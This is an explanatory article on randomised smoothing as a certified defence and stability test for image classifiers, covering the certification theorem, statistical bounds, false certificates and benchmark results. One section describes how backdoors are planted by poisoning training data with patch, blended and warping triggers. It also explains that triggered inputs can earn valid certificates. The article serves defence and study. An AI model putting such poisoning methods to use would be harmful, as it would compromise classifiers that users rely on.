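# Randomised smoothing as a test of neural network output stability and a detector of anomalous behaviour

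## What are randomised smoothing and output-stability testing?

Randomised smoothing is a procedure for neural networks that sort inputs into classes, such as a network that names the object in a photograph. It makes many copies of one input, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and counts how often each answer appears. Researchers developed it to protect against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly so that an ordinary network misclassifies them. The counts also show how easily the network's answer changes when its input does, which a tester may want to know even when defence is not the aim. Output-stability testing is the wider practice of randomly perturbing an input, or the network itself, and measuring how much the outputs change.

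### Classifiers, noise and distance

A network receives an image as a vector, x, which lists one number for each colour channel of each pixel. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier as a function that maps x to a vector of scores, one for each class. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so one can read them as probabilities. A traffic-sign network might give 0.90 to "stop", 0.07 to "speed limit" and 0.03 to "warning". Its answer is the class with the highest score, here "stop".

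Gaussian noise consists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The procedure adds a separate one to every entry in the list. The noise level, σ, is the standard deviation of these numbers, and about two thirds of them fall between −σ and +σ. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) is the standard account of the method and includes some tests on photographs at σ = 0.25. At that level, many values change by a tenth or a quarter of the range from dark to bright, and the picture is covered in visible static.

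Researchers mostly use one of two measures of how far apart two images are. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each value. If one value changes by 0.3, another by 0.4 and the rest stay the same, the ℓ2 distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, here 0.4. The two can differ greatly on whole images. Cohen and colleagues note that an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by all 255 brightness levels, or 100 pixels by 25 levels each. But a shift of one level in every value of the photograph above, which nobody would notice, has an ℓ2 size of about 1.5 and an ℓ∞ size of 0.004. Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25 added to the same photograph has an ℓ2 size of about 97.

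Given a distance, we can define an adversarial example exactly, as an input x + α that the classifier labels differently from x even though the size of α is below some small limit. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered every value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and the network's answer changed from panda to gibbon. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the photograph.

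Such a small change works because the direction is chosen separately for each value. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated whether raising or lowering each value would increase the network's error, then moved it that way. Consider a part of a network that multiplies n input values by weights of average size m and adds up the results. If every value moves by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum shifts by εmn. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel, and the sum typically moves by only about εm√n. For the 150,528 values of our photograph, the random shift is about 388 times smaller. A network can therefore handle heavy random noise and still fail on a change too small for people to see.

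Training a network on noisy images did little to fix this when Goodfellow and colleagues tried it with handwritten digits. Their ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits, and a network trained with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2%. Training on adversarial examples reduced the figure to 17.9%. Randomised smoothing adds noise when the network gives its answer, as well as during training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, identify this as the difference between their method and the earlier attempts that failed.

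### Voting on noisy copies

The base classifier, f, is the original network under test, before anyone adds noise. An illustration by Salman, Sun and colleagues, in *Denoised smoothing*, starts from one picture of an elephant and makes six noisy copies. The base classifier returns "elephant" for four of the copies and "cup" for the other two. These shares, four sixths and two sixths, are an estimate of the noisy output distribution: the share of noisy copies of one input that the network assigns to each class. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the class that the base classifier picks most often, so its answer is "elephant". In symbols:

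p_c(x) = P[ f(x + noise) = c ], with Gaussian noise of level σ

g(x) = the class c for which p_c(x) is largest

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a large network, so the method estimates them by counting the network's outputs on many noisy copies of the input. Six copies are enough to illustrate the method but too few to give a reliable estimate. Cohen and colleagues used as few as 100 copies to predict the class of a photograph, and 100,000 to certify that small changes to the photograph would not change the prediction.

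Li and colleagues warn that the noisy output distribution is different from the scores the network gives a single image. A network may give "elephant" a score of 0.99 on the clean image but classify half of the noisy copies as something else. The definitions above follow Cohen and colleagues, who record only the top-scoring class for each noisy copy. Lecuyer and colleagues instead average the scores over the copies.

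Salman and colleagues also give the elephant picture to a public image-recognition service that was not trained on noisy images. The service labels the clean picture correctly but labels four of its six noisy copies "cup", so the smoothed classifier is wrong. As Cohen and colleagues explain, images with a moderate level of noise have almost no overlap with natural ones, so ordinary training includes nothing like them. People who build a smoothed classifier deal with this by training the base classifier on noisy images or, as Salman and colleagues do, by putting a noise-removing network in front of it. A tester often has to take the network as it is. The four votes for "cup" may then be due to something about this particular elephant picture, or only to the network handling noise badly in general. The tester can tell which only by comparing them with the votes on other ordinary images.

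### The same procedure as a defence and as a test

When used as a defence, smoothing replaces the network's own answer with the majority vote and gives the user a certified radius, the distance within which no change to the input can alter the smoothed classifier's prediction. When smoothing is used as a test, the user still receives the network's own answer, and the spread of the votes measures how stable that answer is.

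The proof applies to the defence, which uses the smoothed classifier g, but not to the test, which examines the base classifier f. Suppose that f returns "stop" for everything near a certain photograph except in a region so small that only one noisy copy in a million lands there. The majority vote is still "stop", so the region does not affect g, but f has an adversarial example that an attacker could find and use. A near-unanimous vote therefore proves that g is robust near the photograph but is only circumstantial evidence that f is. Cohen and colleagues make much the same distinction between smoothing and earlier work. Several groups had used a network's resistance to noise as a stand-in for its resistance to attack, on the hypothesis that the two are linked, while smoothing uses the resistance to noise to construct a different classifier.

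The defence came out of research on differential privacy, which requires anyone publishing results from a database to add enough randomness that changing one person's record can alter the probability of any published result only by a bounded amount. In 2018 Lecuyer and colleagues recognised that a robust classifier needs the same property, with the image in place of the database and the pixels in place of the records. Others had already tried voting on noisy copies, but without a proof. Lecuyer and colleagues' method, PixelDP, had a proof and worked on a network as large as Google's Inception, which earlier provable defences could not handle, but its formula understated the protection. Later that year Li and colleagues used the Rényi divergence to compare the noisy output distributions of neighbouring images, and proved a larger safe distance. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues found the largest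 distance provable from the vote shares alone, and named the method randomised smoothing. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists it among three classes of defence against adversarial examples that have proved resilient, and notes that it reduces accuracy somewhat.

### Backdoors and their triggers

An adversarial example exploits a network as it is, whereas a backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in the network and that appears only in response to a trigger, a particular pattern or change in the input. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) uses x for a clean input, y for its correct class and x′ for the triggered input. A backdoored network classifies x as y, but assigns x′ to a target class chosen by the attacker. The target class is usually the same for all triggered inputs, though an attacker can also shift each class to its neighbour, or redirect inputs from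 a single class only.

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. They add the trigger to some training images, relabel those images with the target class and let training proceed as normal. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, did this to a network that reads handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They tried all 90 pairs of true digit and target digit. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in every case the network classified more than 99.9% of the triggered digits as the target digit. A user who checks such a network on clean images will find nothing wrong. Gu and colleagues then poisoned a traffic-sign detector and photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

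Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in an honest network. They expect backdoors to remain a threat even if somebody fixes the bugs, because networks are meant to respond in special ways to features of the input. Someone who makes adversarial examples needs access only to the finished network, but normally has to work out a new change for each image. Poisoning training data requires the attacker to influence both the training and the later input, as NIST points out, but the attacker can then reuse the trigger at will, and it need not be small.

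Triggers come in many forms, and three of them recur throughout the research on noise testing.

A **fixed patch** covers a few pixels completely and leaves the rest unchanged. The bright corner pixel and the Post-it note are both fixed patches. The change is large where it occurs. Turning a pixel from black to white is a change of ℓ∞ size 1, the maximum.

A **blended pattern** lies faintly over the whole image. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, using a Hello Kitty cartoon in one version and a square of random speckle in another. For a pattern k and an image x, the triggered image is αk + (1 − α)x, where α sets the strength. With α at 0.1, a mid-grey value of 0.5 under a white part of the pattern becomes 0.55. No pixel value can change by more than 0.1, but nearly all of them change, so the ℓ2 size of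 the change can reach 39 for a large photograph. Chen and colleagues added 115 blended images to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000, which was enough to make the network identify over 80% of triggered faces as the target person.

An **image-specific change** alters different pixels in different images. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) observed that earlier attacks had used the same trigger for every image, and made the trigger depend on the input instead. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, also produced image-specific changes, by stretching the image very slightly. They draw random displacements for a four-by-four grid of points, interpolate a smooth displacement for every pixel in between, and apply this same warp to every image that should carry the trigger. Its effect on the pixel values depends on the picture, because pixels change a lot along a sharp edge and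 hardly at all in a clear sky. In a test with human inspectors, people misjudged 28% of the images, against less than 8% for each of four earlier kinds of trigger. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the backdoored network classified 94.15% of clean images correctly and 99.55% of warped ones as the target class.

Any test based on noise depends mainly on how noise affects the trigger. Trigger robustness is the probability that the network still assigns a triggered input to the target class after noise is added. A network may detect a faint pattern in noise far stronger than the pattern is at any one pixel, because it can add up small aligned changes over 150,000 values. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a bold patch will survive noise and a faint pattern will not.

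### What a tester may want to know

People run output-stability tests for different reasons, and a good result for one purpose is often no use for another.

The question *"Is this prediction brittle?"* concerns one input and doesn't imply that anyone tampered with it. A blurred photograph that lies between two classes will split the votes even if nobody has altered it. The split is useful to a user who only wants to know when to distrust an answer.

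A split vote is at best a clue that somebody tampered with an input, since untampered photographs produce split votes too. Tampering also doesn't always make an output unstable. Nguyen and Tran describe a detector called STRIP, which relies on the output for a triggered image persisting under perturbations that would change the output for a clean one. So a detector that uses votes may have to flag unusually steady votes as well as scattered ones.

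The question *Is this model backdoored?* concerns the network, and the tester may have to answer it before the network goes into service. Popovic and colleagues describe a developer who obtains a network from an untrusted supplier, has a small set of clean images and can only run the network and look at its outputs. This developer has no triggered input to add noise to, so the test has to rely on the network's behaviour on clean inputs, or on triggers that the developer constructs by guesswork.

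We can score a detector of tampering or backdoors by two rates. The true positive rate is the share of anomalous cases that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of normal cases that it wrongly flags. The false positive rate tends to matter more than it seems to. If one input in a thousand carries a trigger, a detector that catches every trigger with a false positive rate of 5% will still raise about fifty false alarms for each real one. Both rates also depend on the attacker. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs the attack with it in mind, and NIST records many defences that did well against weaker attackers but failed against adaptive ones.

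## What does randomised smoothing guarantee, and why?

Randomised smoothing guarantees that no change smaller than the certified radius can alter the smoothed classifier's prediction. A theorem by Cohen and colleagues gives a formula for the radius based on the votes on noisy copies of the image. Its proof relies on little more than the shape of the bell curve that the noise follows.

### The theorem

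Take an image x and a noise level σ. Let A be the class that the base classifier f picks most often on noisy copies of x. Suppose that f picks A with probability at least pA and picks each other class with probability at most pB, where pB is no larger than pA. Now let someone change the image by δ. The smoothed classifier still returns A for x + δ as long as ‖δ‖, the ℓ2 size of the change, is less than

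R = (σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) ]

Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below z, so Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) = 0.84 and Φ(2) = 0.977. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a share back into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.8) = 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. Φ⁻¹ grows without limit as the share approaches 1, but slowly. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33, Φ⁻¹(0.999) = 3.09 and Φ⁻¹(0.9999) = 3.72.

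Suppose that σ is 0.5, the top class has 70% of the votes and no other class has more than 10%. Then R = 0.25 × (0.52 + 1.28) = 0.45. In practice most people use a simpler formula that needs only pA. The other classes together cannot have more than 1 − pA, so one can put pB = 1 − pA, and because the bell curve is symmetrical the formula reduces to

R = σ Φ⁻¹(pA)

In the example, the simpler formula gives a radius of 0.26 instead of 0.45. The loss is usually smaller because votes that do not go to the top class tend to go to a single runner-up, as Cohen and colleagues observed. The simpler formula also gives no radius when the top class has less than half of the votes, whereas the full formula still gives a small one for a split of 40% against 30%.

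The theorem holds for base classifiers of any size or design, even those that answer partly at random. But Voráček and Hein (2022) point out in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that the classifier's output must not depend on earlier calls. A program that returned one class for its first million calls and another afterwards would pass the certification and then break the guarantee.

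### Why the theorem holds

The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and the noisy copies of x + δ form a cloud of the same shape centred ‖δ‖ away. If this shift is small compared with σ, the two clouds overlap heavily. The base classifier f gives a noisy image the same label whichever cloud it came from, so if f labels most of the original cloud A, it must also label a good part of the shifted cloud A. The proof makes "a good part" exact by deriving the smallest share of the shifted cloud that any network could label A, given the share of the original cloud it labels A.

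Imagine someone who wants to build the most fragile network that fits the votes. This designer must give the label A to a region that holds a share pA of the original cloud, and wants the region to hold as little of the shifted cloud as possible. Suppose for simplicity that there are only four cells to label:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the original cloud | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
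| Share of the shifted cloud | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Shifted ÷ original | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 4 |

Suppose A has to hold 70% of the original cloud. Cells 1 and 2 together hold that much and only 30% of the shifted cloud, while cells 1, 3 and 4 also hold 70% of the original but 80% of the shifted cloud. The designer does best by adding cells in order of the ratio in the bottom row, lowest first, until A holds the required share.

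This plan is always the best one by the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. Let t be the ratio at which the designer stops. A rival region with the same share of the original cloud must replace some cells whose ratio is at most t with cells whose ratio is above t. The two sets of cells hold equal shares of the original cloud, so the added cells must hold more of the shifted cloud, which makes the network less fragile. Neyman and Pearson intended the lemma for a different use, deciding from a single observation which of two distributions it came from, with a cap on the rate of false alarms.

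For two Gaussian clouds, the ratio at a point z is

exp[ δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ]

The only part of this that varies with z is δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the change δ, so the proof only has to deal with one direction, even for a photograph with 150,528 values. The ratio is lowest at the points furthest from x in the direction opposite to δ. The designer therefore assigns the answer A starting with those points and continuing up to a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The region on one side of a flat boundary is called a half-space, and the most fragile network answers A in this half-space and something else beyond it.

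The rest is a calculation with one bell curve. In any single direction, the noise has a standard deviation of σ, so a half-space that holds a share pA of the original cloud must end at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) beyond x. Moving the image by ‖δ‖ straight towards the boundary leaves a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖. The share of the shifted cloud that is still in the half-space is then

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ )

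and no network can leave A with less. With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.8, the boundary is 0.42 from x. After a change of size 0.2, class A still has at least 67% of the votes, and after a change of 0.4 at least 52%. At 0.42 the guaranteed share falls to exactly one half. With only two classes this completes the proof, since A wins as long as it has more than half of the votes.

With more classes, the designer also wants a rival class B to gain as much as possible. By the same argument with the order of the cells reversed, B's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). A stays ahead while its lowest possible share is above B's highest possible share, and solving that inequality for ‖δ‖ gives the formula for R. The formula divides by two because A's share can fall by ‖δ‖/σ on the Φ⁻¹ scale while B's rises by the same amount.

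### What "tight" means

Cohen and colleagues call the bound tight, and the half-space network shows why. It has exactly the observed vote shares at x, but if ‖δ‖ is slightly larger than R, its smoothed version changes its answer at x + δ. A tester who knows only the vote shares cannot rule out that this is the network under test, so no proof could guarantee a larger radius from those shares alone. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) notes that the certificate is the tightest possible given only the prediction probability under the noise, so a larger radius requires further information about the base classifier.

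Most networks are not the worst case, so the true safe distance can be far larger than R. Cohen and colleagues give an extreme example in which each input is a single number. Let σ be 1, and let f return "no" for inputs between −0.61 and 0.61 and "yes" everywhere else. At x = 0, about 46% of the noisy copies fall in the "no" band and 54% outside it, which gives a certified radius of only 0.1. But the share of copies in the band is largest at x = 0 and falls in either direction, so the smoothed classifier returns "yes" for every input and its true safe distance is infinite. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) describe certificates as sound but not complete in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*. The smoothed prediction is stable wherever a certificate exists, but the lack of one doesn't show that an attack would succeed.

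### From votes to a certificate

The theorem uses the probabilities of the network's answers under noise, which a tester can only estimate from a sample. Cohen and colleagues first run the network on a small batch of noisy copies of the input, typically 100, and take the most common answer as the candidate class. They then discard those answers, draw a much larger batch with new noise and count how many of the new copies the network assigns to the candidate class.

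The fresh batch avoids a bias. If two classes are equally likely and a tester draws 100 copies, one class will probably lead by a few votes. Choosing the leader and then estimating its probability from the same votes would overestimate it. A wrong choice in the small batch does little harm, because a class without a real majority will almost always fail in the large batch.

The next step is to estimate pA from the large batch. Suppose that k of its n copies receive the candidate class. The share k/n is too high an estimate about half of the time, so the usual choice is the Clopper-Pearson lower bound (1934). For each possible value of pA, one calculates the probability that k or more copies would receive the candidate class, and rejects the value as too low if that probability is α or less (usually 0.001). *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial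 Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) defines the bound as the lower edge of the remaining values. Statistical software can compute it directly as a quantile of the beta distribution, which *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) writes as Beta⁻¹(α; k, n − k + 1).

If the lower bound is above one half, the procedure returns the candidate class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise it abstains, returning no certificate. With 1,000 copies and α = 0.001, it abstains unless the network assigns at least 550 copies to the candidate class.

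A user who wants only the smoothed classifier's answer, without a radius, needs fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues compare the two leading classes, return the leader only if a fair coin would rarely produce a split that uneven, and otherwise abstain. If 100 copies divide between two classes, the leader needs at least 67 of them. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, which cannot alter the true majority but can bring the votes so close to even that the procedure keeps abstaining.

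### What the 99.9% refers to

With α = 0.001, the tester has 99.9% confidence that the lower bound is below pA. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the tester draws unrepresentative noise and overestimates pA, in which case the stated radius R may be too large. If the bound is below pA, the guarantee holds against every change smaller than R, so the 99.9% is not the proportion of attacks that fail.

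The chance of error applies to each image separately, so someone who certifies 10,000 images should allow for about ten faulty radii, without knowing which they are. Voráček adds that the confidence level describes how often the procedure works over many runs and does not guarantee any single estimate once it has been made. If 100,000 copies fall just short of the desired radius, the tester cannot draw more and try again, because the first attempt has already used up the permitted chance of error. Voráček replaces the single bound with a confidence sequence, a series of bounds, one after each copy, designed to all hold together. The tester can then stop as soon as the answer is clear or continue if it is not.

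### A worked example

The table applies the procedure with σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence.

| Copies that agree | Lower bound on pA | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 540 of 1,000 | 0.491 | abstains |
| 800 of 1,000 | 0.758 | 0.35 |
| 80,000 of 100,000 | 0.796 | 0.41 |
| 100 of 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 of 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 of 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
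| 1,000,000 of 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

When 80% of the copies agree, a larger sample increases the radius only a little. If pA were known to be exactly 0.8, the radius would be 0.42. A sample of 1,000 copies already gives 0.35, and a sample of 100,000 brings the radius most of the way to 0.42.

If pA = p, the chance that all n copies agree is pⁿ. When they do all agree, the lower bound on pA is therefore the value of p for which pⁿ = α, which is α^(1/n). Suppose that 1,000 copies agree and the tester wants 99.9% confidence (α = 0.001). A network with pA = 0.99 would produce this result only about once in 23,000 attempts, so the tester can rule that value out. With pA = 0.995 it would happen about once in 150 attempts, which is too often to rule out. The lower bound is 0.9931.

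The number of copies therefore limits the certified radius, however stable the network is. A network that returned the same class for every possible image would have an infinite safe distance, but 100,000 copies would certify a radius of only 1.91. Certifying a radius of 2.0 would take about 218,000 unanimous copies. The results of Cohen and colleagues, who used 100,000 copies per photograph, show this limit. At σ = 0.5, their smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 29% at a radius of 1.5 and zero at a radius of 2.0. Raising the limit by using more copies takes a lot of computing. Even 100,000 copies each for 50,000 ImageNet images would take over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, according to *RRISE* (2026).

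### Two ways to get a false certificate

The proof compares two clouds and a fixed region, and the comparison can fail if some noisy copies are left out of the count. Some systems discard copies on which the network is unsure and count only the confident ones. The share of copies kept can change as the image moves, and the proof does not limit that change. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that the discarded copies must stay in the total. Suppose that nine in ten copies are discarded and that 90% of the rest are labelled A. Then only 9% of all the copies were both kept and labelled A. If there is only one other class, with 1% of all the copies, the valid radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.25. Leaving out the discarded copies and using pA = 0.9 would wrongly give a radius of 0.64.

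Khilji and colleagues found this error in a published system that keeps a noisy copy only if the network's highest score is above 0.9. They selected 128 images without looking at the network's output, searched near each one, and confirmed that the prediction changed inside the supposedly safe radius for 12 of them. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, the faulty calculation gave a correct prediction and a radius above 0.5 for 60% of the images, while a valid calculation for the same system gave 32%. The figure was 39% when no copies were discarded, so the filter made the system look much safer while lowering the percentage that could be proved.

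The other false certificate comes from rounding. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that takes a single number, subtracts 210/255, adds it back and checks whether the result equals the original number. Because of rounding, the check succeeds for nearly every noisy copy of 210/255 but for fewer than half of the noisy copies of 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around 210/255, even though the smoothed prediction is different at 0, which is 0.82 away.

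They extended the trick to images by deliberately building a classifier with a certified accuracy of 100% at a radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, although every photograph had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. But for the ordinary image classifiers they tested, certificates computed with a corrected procedure were very similar to the standard ones. The problem matters most if a supplier has a motive to fake a certificate, and for images the correction adds almost no computing time.

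### What a valid certificate does not cover

A certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the base classifier, which can still have adversarial examples close to x. The exception is a linear classifier with two classes. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing changes none of its predictions and that the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. Modern networks are not linear, so anyone who certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the original network has no guarantee.

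A certificate also doesn't mean that the answer is right. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a classifier that ignores its input and returns one fixed class with probability 0.75. The classifier is useless, but every image gets a certificate, with a radius of about 0.34 at σ = 0.5. Real networks can also be stable and wrong. When Cohen and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per ImageNet photograph at σ = 0.25, the procedure reported the smoothed classifier's answer faithfully for 99% of the photographs, and that answer was wrong for 30% of them.

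An image that an attacker has already altered can also have a certificate. If the attacker has moved it far enough into the wrong class's region, the certificate guarantees that small changes will not restore the correct answer. Cullen and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that a certificate provides no information about whether someone has attacked the image, and that only its absence gives a user something reliable to act on. Distance is the same in both directions, so if the attacker cannot have moved the image by more than 0.3 and the altered image has a certified radius of 0.5, the smoothed classifier would have given the original image the same answer. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe this as the standard use of a certificate, and Cullen and colleagues accept the reasoning when the attacker's changes have a known limit. But that limit is an assumption about the attacker,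 and counting votes cannot confirm it.

Someone who plants a backdoor has no reason to keep the trigger within such a limit. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each colour value by 0.5 has an ℓ2 size of about 17, roughly nine times the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify at σ = 0.5. A clean photograph of a stop sign can therefore have a valid certificate for "stop" even though adding the sticker activates the backdoor.

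The triggered photograph may then get its own certificate. Trigger robustness is pA for the triggered input. If the model classifies all 1,000 noisy copies of the sign with the sticker as "speed limit", the procedure issues a valid certificate for "speed limit" with a radius of 1.23. *Backdoor Smoothing* (Grosse, Lee and colleagues, 2020) found that working triggers tend to produce stable answers. In tests with 250 noisy copies per image, on CIFAR-10 and a set of small clothing pictures, noise changed the output less often for triggered images than for clean ones. The more reliably a trigger worked, the more stable the output was. A tester who treats a large radius as a sign of safety would therefore rate some triggered inputs among the safest. The stability can also help defenders, because *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) applies the Neyman-Pearson argument to triggers to prove that some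 backdoors must be detectable.

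## How far does the guarantee reach in practice?

Researchers measure progress by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues reached 49% on ImageNet for changes with an ℓ2 size below 127/255, or about 0.5. No other kind of certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs at the time. This radius is modest, covering a change to one colour value of about half its range, or a change to every value in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph of about a third of one brightness level.

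### Certified accuracy since 2019

The theorem already gives the largest radius that the vote shares allow, so much of the later improvement came from base classifiers that are more accurate on noisy inputs. Salman and colleagues' noise-removing network made it possible to smooth an existing classifier without retraining it, but certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was only 33%. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced that network with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths, so it can clean the noisy inputs that smoothing creates.

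The model takes as input an image dimmed by some factor s and mixed with noise of strength √(1 − s²). To clean a copy with noise level σ (on the model's own pixel scale), Carlini and colleagues find the s for which √(1 − s²)/s = σ, multiply the copy by s and run the model on it. Image generators apply the model many times in small steps, but a single step took less computation and led to more accurate labels. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the further steps, each of which adds a little new noise, only destroy information about the original picture. An ordinary classifier then labels the cleaned copy. They reached a certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5, 14 points above the previous best, without retraining either network. Some of the gain may be due to the classifier, which had been trained on extra images and was 88.6% accurate on clean photographs.

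Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained one network to represent noisy and clean versions of a picture in the same way, so it needs no separate denoiser. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, kept the diffusion model but varied the noise level from image to image. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet as a percentage. Sun and colleagues' figures all come from one system, while the other rows show the best result from several noise levels at each radius.

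| | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues (2018) | 16 | – | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 |
| Salman and colleagues (2020) | 33 | 14 | 6 | – |
| Carlini and colleagues (2022) | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| Lei and colleagues (2025) | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 |
| Sun and colleagues (2025) | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Lei and colleagues report that they beat Carlini and colleagues' 2022 method at every radius, but they reran that method with a smaller classifier. The figures Carlini and colleagues published are still the highest in the table at radii of 0.5 and 1.0. Lei and colleagues lead by two or three points at 1.5 and 2.0, but chance alone could produce a difference of that size, since they tested 500 photographs and Carlini and colleagues tested 1,000.

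At a radius of 3.0, the accuracy of Carlini and colleagues' method falls to 13.1%, against 23.4% for the best earlier method. The number of copies may explain part of the gap. They used 10,000 copies and a σ of at most 1.0, so at least 9,997 copies must agree to reach a radius of 3.0. With 100,000 copies, the usual number in earlier work, about 100 can disagree.

Many papers instead report the average certified radius over all test images. An earlier paper from Sun and Mao's group, *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024), proves that a useless classifier can score arbitrarily high on this measure. Suppose a classifier always answers "cat" and a tenth of the images are cats. Its votes are unanimous at any noise level, so at σ = 100 the procedure certifies a radius of about 380 for every cat, and the average over all images is about 38. The group also found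 that training methods which raised the average made networks less robust on difficult images.

### The choice of noise level

Since R = σΦ⁻¹(pA), doubling σ doubles the radius only if the votes stay the same, and stronger noise changes the votes by hiding more of the picture. Sun and colleagues ran Carlini and colleagues' method on ImageNet at two noise levels. At σ = 0.5, the method classified 74.4% of photographs correctly, and certified accuracy was 64.4% at a radius of 0.5 and zero at 2.0. At σ = 1.0, the three figures were 56.0%, 47.8% and 24.0%. Certified accuracy fell to zero at σ = 0.5 because 10,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most 1.60 at that noise level, even if they all receive the same label.

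The same noise degrades small images more than large ones. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, the method classified only 48.0% correctly at σ = 1.0, even though it had ten classes to choose from instead of 1,000. A network can reduce the noise by averaging neighbouring pixels, and a larger image has more of them. One CIFAR-10 pixel covers as much of the scene as a 7 by 7 block in a 224 by 224 photograph, and averaging the block's 49 noise values reduces σ from 1.0 to 0.14.

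The best noise level also differs from one image to the next, but a program can't just pick the σ that gives each image the largest radius. An attacker's change to the image might alter that choice, and the theorem only applies to votes taken at the same σ. Sun and colleagues prove that a varying σ is safe if it stays constant throughout the certified region. They use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ, certify that choice as well, and report the smaller of the two radii. The two chances of error add up, so each certificate gets half of the total error allowed. The guarantee keeps its original form, and the proof checker Lean has verified the proofs. The gain on ImageNet is limited. Compared with a fixed σ of 0.5, the system loses one to five points at radii of 0.5 to 1.5 and gains 17 points at 2.0. On CIFAR-10 it took about 60% more computing time.

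All these systems use a base classifier that can handle noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* tests standard smoothing on an ImageNet network trained only on clean photographs. At σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier gave a certified correct answer for 0.4% of photographs, even with the required radius set to zero. Training on noisy photographs raised this to 56.5%. Li (2026) found a similar increase for language models that classify network traffic, in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*. A tester can therefore expect almost no certificates at this noise level from an ordinary network that wasn't trained on noise, whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

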